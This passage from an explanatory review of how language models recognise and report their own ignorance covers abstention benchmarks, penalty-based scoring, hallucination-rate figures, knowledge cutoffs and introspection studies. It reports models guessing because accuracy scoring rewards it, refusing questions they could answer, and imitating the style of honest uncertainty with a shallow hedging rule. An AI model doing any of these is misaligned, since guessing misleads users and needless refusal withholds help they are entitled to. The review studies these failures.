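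The conflict may arise partly because a model's ranking of questions can transfer to a new subject even when its threshold doesn't. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic problems very well but was badly calibrated on them. RLCR kept its AUROC on new question sets, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A fixed threshold can then make a model refuse too much in one subject and too little in another. A few hundred graded questions from the new subject might be enough to reset the threshold, but they would not help where the ranking is poor, as it was for the story passages.

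### Its own ignorance or a flawed question

Many people are named John Smith, so a model asked "When was John Smith born?" should ask which one the user means. "When was Adam Kalai born?" has a single answer, but if the model hasn't learned it, it should say that it doesn't know or look it up. A low count of how often a fact appeared in training might warn that the model hasn't learned it, but the question about John Smith would be ambiguous however often the training data mentioned each of them.

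Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built UA-Bench to test whether models can tell a flawed question from one that is beyond their abilities. It has over 3,500 questions, some hard but answerable and others ambiguous or missing information. A model must give an answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question is flawed, or "Model Uncertain" if the question is sound but the model can't answer it.

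An F1 score for each kind of uncertainty combines the share of cases a model catches (recall) with how rarely it confuses the two kinds (precision). Suppose a model replies "Model Uncertain" to half the sound questions it fails to answer and to 10% of the flawed ones. Adjusted for the different numbers of sound and flawed questions, its precision is 50/(50 + 10), or 83%. Its recall is 50%, so its F1 is 62.5%. The table gives results for some of the 18 models on questions that require factual knowledge. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

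| Model | Accuracy on sound questions | F1, flawed question | F1, own ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4% | 69.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 5.3% | 60.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0% | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 14.4% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3% | 72.0% | 29.0% |

All seven models were better at recognising flawed questions than their own ignorance. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly, but when it failed, it rarely identified its own ignorance as the reason. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

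The scores don't penalise a model for refusing questions that it could have answered. A model that replied "Model Uncertain" to every sound question and "Data Uncertain" to every flawed one would score 100% on both, with an accuracy of zero. A high F1 with a low accuracy could therefore mean that a model is good at identifying the questions it can't answer or that it refuses too many that it could.

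Ren and colleagues report that thinking often makes models worse at recognising their own limits. On mathematics problems, thinking lowered the F1 score for recognising their own ignorance at all five sizes of Qwen3, and the largest model's score fell from 84.8% to zero. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason treat every problem as solvable, so they attribute their failures to the question. But on knowledge questions, thinking raised the score at three of the five sizes.

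They also trained two small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on rewritten mathematics problems, some of which lacked necessary information. The reward was higher for naming the right kind of uncertainty than for giving a wrong answer. The models improved at recognising both kinds of uncertainty, on knowledge questions as well as mathematics, without losing accuracy.

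## What released models say about their own limits

Ren and colleagues taught small Qwen3 models to admit ignorance by rewarding an admission more than a wrong answer. But most of the tests that developers use to compare released models count only right answers, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues describe a model asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing earns about three points, and accuracy scoring doesn't penalize the roughly 997 wrong answers.

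Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The penalty sets a confidence threshold, as rewarding abstention does in training. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points therefore correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and any guess is worthwhile. If the question doesn't mention the penalty, the model has to guess how cautious the grader wants it to be.

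In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score they would have got by declining every question.

A negative score also means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Poor discrimination can't explain the negative scores, because a model with the same well-calibrated confidence in every answer would decline everything at a high threshold. The four models were either overconfident or did not act on their confidence.

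Kalai and colleagues want to change how widely used tests are scored, because one good test of hallucination has little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing. The *Nature* experiment supports this only indirectly, because it changed the instructions given to already trained models. Their argument is about what developers would train models to do if the widely used tests penalised errors.

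### What each percentage divides by

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two older models show how much the choice of measure matters. The first three rows of the table are the published figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | Divided by | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (accuracy) | All questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers (error rate) | All questions | 26% | 75% |
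| No answer (abstention rate) | All questions | 52% | 1% |
| Right answers | Answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong | All questions | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If o4-mini had withheld half of its answers at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 12%. GPT-5-thinking-mini withheld about half and still got 22% of all questions right, so most of the answers it withheld would probably have been wrong. The comparison is loose because the two models may not know the same facts.

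The company Artificial Analysis runs a larger test that penalises errors, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The test's "hallucination rate", the measure in the fifth row above, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals.

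### Figures for recent models

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test began in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results from 1 November 2026 on a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Slightly newer models have since come out, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon as the top three for general ability.

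The published figures are enough to calculate the full breakdown for some models. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. If *a* is its accuracy, then *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, which gives *a* ≈ 0.59. The table also includes GPT-5.5. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that it had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 on the older questions.

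| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 (older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly and Carbon makes far fewer errors, so their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With these replies, Fable would lead if the penalty were less than about half a point. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 2. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable −130, though Fable might abstain more if such a penalty were included in the question.

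Carbon's low error rate doesn't show how many right answers it withholds. Finding out would require making it answer every question. If it then matched Fable's 68%, it would currently be withholding about 14% of its right answers and 86% of its wrong ones. Its decision to answer or decline, treated as a two-level confidence score, would have an AUROC of about 0.86. That is just above the usual range Yona and colleagues found in published work, but below the 0.95 at which abstaining loses almost no right answers.

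The hallucination rate alone can be misleading because it does not measure how much a model knows. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about 1 billion weights. It declined or only partly answered almost every question it did not get right. In November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

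The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, so its rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 20/25, or 80%, with no additional errors. The measures conflicted less sharply for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, while its score on the test improved by 7 points over Opus 4.8.

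Artificial Analysis reported a net score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra on the older questions and 43 for Fable 5.1. The three most accurate models each answered at least 65% of the questions correctly. Astra was not among them, so given its net score, it answered at most about 21% incorrectly, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI reports a much lower rate for Astra, but the figure comes from its own evaluation and has changed. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Astra's 2% and Argon's 4% come from different tests, so they don't show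 that Astra is more honest.

Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which facts they lack. Claude Fable 5 fits this description, since Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its lead in June mainly to higher accuracy. The Gemini models fit it less well. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model, compared with 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon on the revised questions. Rare facts can't have become that much more common on the web between these releases, so most of the change probably comes from how Google trained the later models to respond when they are unsure.

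### The knowledge cutoff

The limit released models report most often is the date when their training text ends. For example, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5. Coverage thins out well before the cutoff, so the date alone overstates how much the model knows about the period leading up to it.

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. A court case first appears in news stories, and later in legal commentary, encyclopedia articles and reports on similar cases. If an event gains 20 sentences a month that mention both relevant entities, an event from a month before the cutoff has 20 such sentences in the training text, and one from a year before has 240. With those counts, the formula that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their Llama-style model gives a 39% chance of recall for the newer event and 54% for the older one. Real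 events usually get a burst of coverage first, which narrows the gap for major news but does little for events that nobody reported at the time.

The training text can also be older than its date suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well open models predicted versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months. The date of the version a model predicts best is its "effective cutoff" for that source, which shows roughly how recent its knowledge of the source is. This often differed from the cutoff the developer had reported. The researchers traced the difference to the large amount of old text in new collections of web pages, and to programs that remove duplicates but miss copies that differ slightly, which leaves many outdated versions of a page.

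Anthropic's documentation lists a training data cutoff for each Claude model and a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data runs to July 2025, but the reliable cutoff is January 2025. Even the earlier date is an average over subjects, so a model may know about a national election held the month before it but not about a village election held three years earlier.

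A model can't easily work out either date from its training text, most of which people wrote before the model existed. Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff in the instructions that Claude receives before a conversation. When Claude tells a user that its knowledge ends in January 2025, the statement is true and useful, but Claude would repeat a wrong date just as readily if the instructions contained one. It can decline a question about a football final in 2027 by comparing that year with its cutoff, without trying to recall anything. This comparison doesn't help with the obituary, which may have appeared in 1998, long before the cutoff.

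### When "I don't know" is an honest report

A model might decline to give the birthday of the person in the obituary because it learned in chat training to decline most questions about obscure names, or because it can't recall a date. The user sees the same sentence in both cases, but only the second reply depends on what the model has learned about this person.

Yona and colleagues warn that models may imitate the style of honest uncertainty with a simple rule, such as always hedging when a question contains a rare name. The rule would do well on most tests, because models recall few facts about obscure people. It fails in the exceptional cases where how often a name appeared in training doesn't match what the model knows about the person. A model following the rule would decline to give an obscure person's birthday that it had memorised from a single obituary, and would invent the name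 of a famous person's primary school.

Training a model on invented people, with the birthplace left out of some biographies, could also show whether it declines to answer out of habit or because it doesn't know. If the model gave the birthplaces it had learned and declined to give the others, the difference would have to come from what it had learned about each person, because the names would be equally familiar. If it declined in both groups, and a test such as Calderon and colleagues' showed that it had stored the birthplaces it was given, it would be following a habit.

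When Che and Li copied a familiarity signal from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones, Llama 3.1 8B abstained more often, closing most of the gap between its normal abstention rates on the two kinds of question. Its refusals therefore depend partly on its internal state. But the signal may reflect whether the model recognises the name, in which case "I don't recognise this person" would be a more accurate report than "I don't know the date".

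Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested reports about internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the direction for a concept to Claude's hidden states and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some of its reports therefore depend on its internal state, but they aren't reliable enough for a user to depend on. The test also provides little evidence about whether models can tell when they lack a fact.

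### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

In a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Yona and colleagues propose a standard they call faithful uncertainty. Under this standard, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. A model can meet the standard without knowing whether it is right. DeepSeek-V3 fails it on Kalai's birthday because it gave three different dates without expressing doubt. It would have passed if it had called each date a guess.

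They argue that faithful uncertainty is easier to reach than eliminating errors. To avoid every error, a model's answers have to match the world, but to be faithfully uncertain, its words only have to match its own probabilities, which its weights determine. They compare this to how patients trust a doctor for distinguishing a diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for knowing everything.

The weakness of the standard is that a model can be consistently wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most methods of measuring uncertainty in language models only group similar answers, so they detect whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct. A model that named Sydney as the capital of Australia every time would count as faithful if it sounded sure. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix.

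Alignment training makes this problem worse. Yona and colleagues note that it tends to make models favour one answer and become overconfident. If it led DeepSeek-V3 to answer 3 July every time, the model could sound sure about Kalai's birthday by the consistency standard, although it would know no more than before. Consistency is therefore a better standard for a model that still has the spread of answers it had as a base model.

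The difference between an honest mistake and a lie may also explain why models don't confess to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues cite an attempt to train models to admit their own misbehaviour, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for false facts. They suggest that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

### Predicting one's own errors

If a model has access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own errors better than an outsider who knows only how often each fact appeared in training. The outsider can at best hedge well on rare names, so any advantage the model has must come from something other than frequency.

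Suppose 100 people each have one obituary in the training text, and the model recalls 30 of their birthdays. Because the counts are all the same, the outsider has to give every question a 30% chance of being answered correctly, which is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the model assigns an 80% chance to 25 of the questions and gets 20 of them right, and assigns a 13% chance to the other 75 and gets 10 right. It is equally well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.80. Frequency can't explain that gain, because every fact has the same count.

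In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) developed the comparison between a model's predictions about itself and an outsider's, though they did not test recall of facts or use training counts. They trained one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, and trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model usually predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. This advantage remained after further training changed the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating memorised descriptions of itself. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks, such as those with long replies.

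*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no such advantage on a different task. The researchers asked 21 open models questions about grammar and word prediction, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Unlike Binder's models, these were not specially trained to predict themselves, so the two results are compatible.

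The evidence that models know when they will make factual errors is weak. In the comparisons by Kadavath's and Kapoor's groups, models had little or no advantage in predicting their own results. Ni and colleagues' results are a little more favourable. Averaged over their three subjects, the pair count alone agreed with correctness 79% of the time, and adding the model's confidence raised this to 82.6%, so confidence seems to provide some information beyond frequency. But the counts came from Wikipedia, and counts from the real training data might have predicted correctness just as well without the model's confidence.

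Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models with games instead of asking them about themselves. A model does better in these games if it acts on its own confidence, for instance by answering some questions and passing others to a teammate. Recent models could do this to some extent, but only coarsely. A decisive test for recall would compare a model's choices with those of an outsider who knew exactly how often each fact appeared in training, how each question was worded and how a similar model had answered. Similar models tend to miss the same rare facts, so if the model chose better than this outsider, that would be strong evidence that it uses its own state.

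### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues cite it for the principle that a model should indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be incorrect.

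How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the distances between the five results, not just their ranking. Suppose a plain right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.3 and a plain wrong answer −1. A model should then decline when its chance of being right is below 27%, hedge between 27% and 78%, and answer plainly above that. If hedging removed most of the value of a right answer and barely reduced the penalty for a wrong one, it would never be the best choice. The usual tests can't reward hedging because they sort replies only into right answers, errors and abstentions.

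Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. A model that reliably recalls an obscure person's birthday but hedges about it also falls short of this standard, even if it never gives a wrong date. A low hallucination rate can't show that a model meets the standard, because a model can lower its rate by declining questions it could have answered.

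Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer confident answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. They reply that a model can express doubt about only one date or line of code and state the rest plainly. This again requires the model to identify which date or line is uncertain.

Released models can often search the web instead of guessing or declining to answer. They still have to decide when to search and what to do when a web page contradicts what they recall. Yona and colleagues report that current search agents look up far more than they need to, and that tests which grade only the final answer don't reveal this. They propose penalising a model for looking up facts it can already recall, and for following a poor source that contradicts them, even if its final answer is right.
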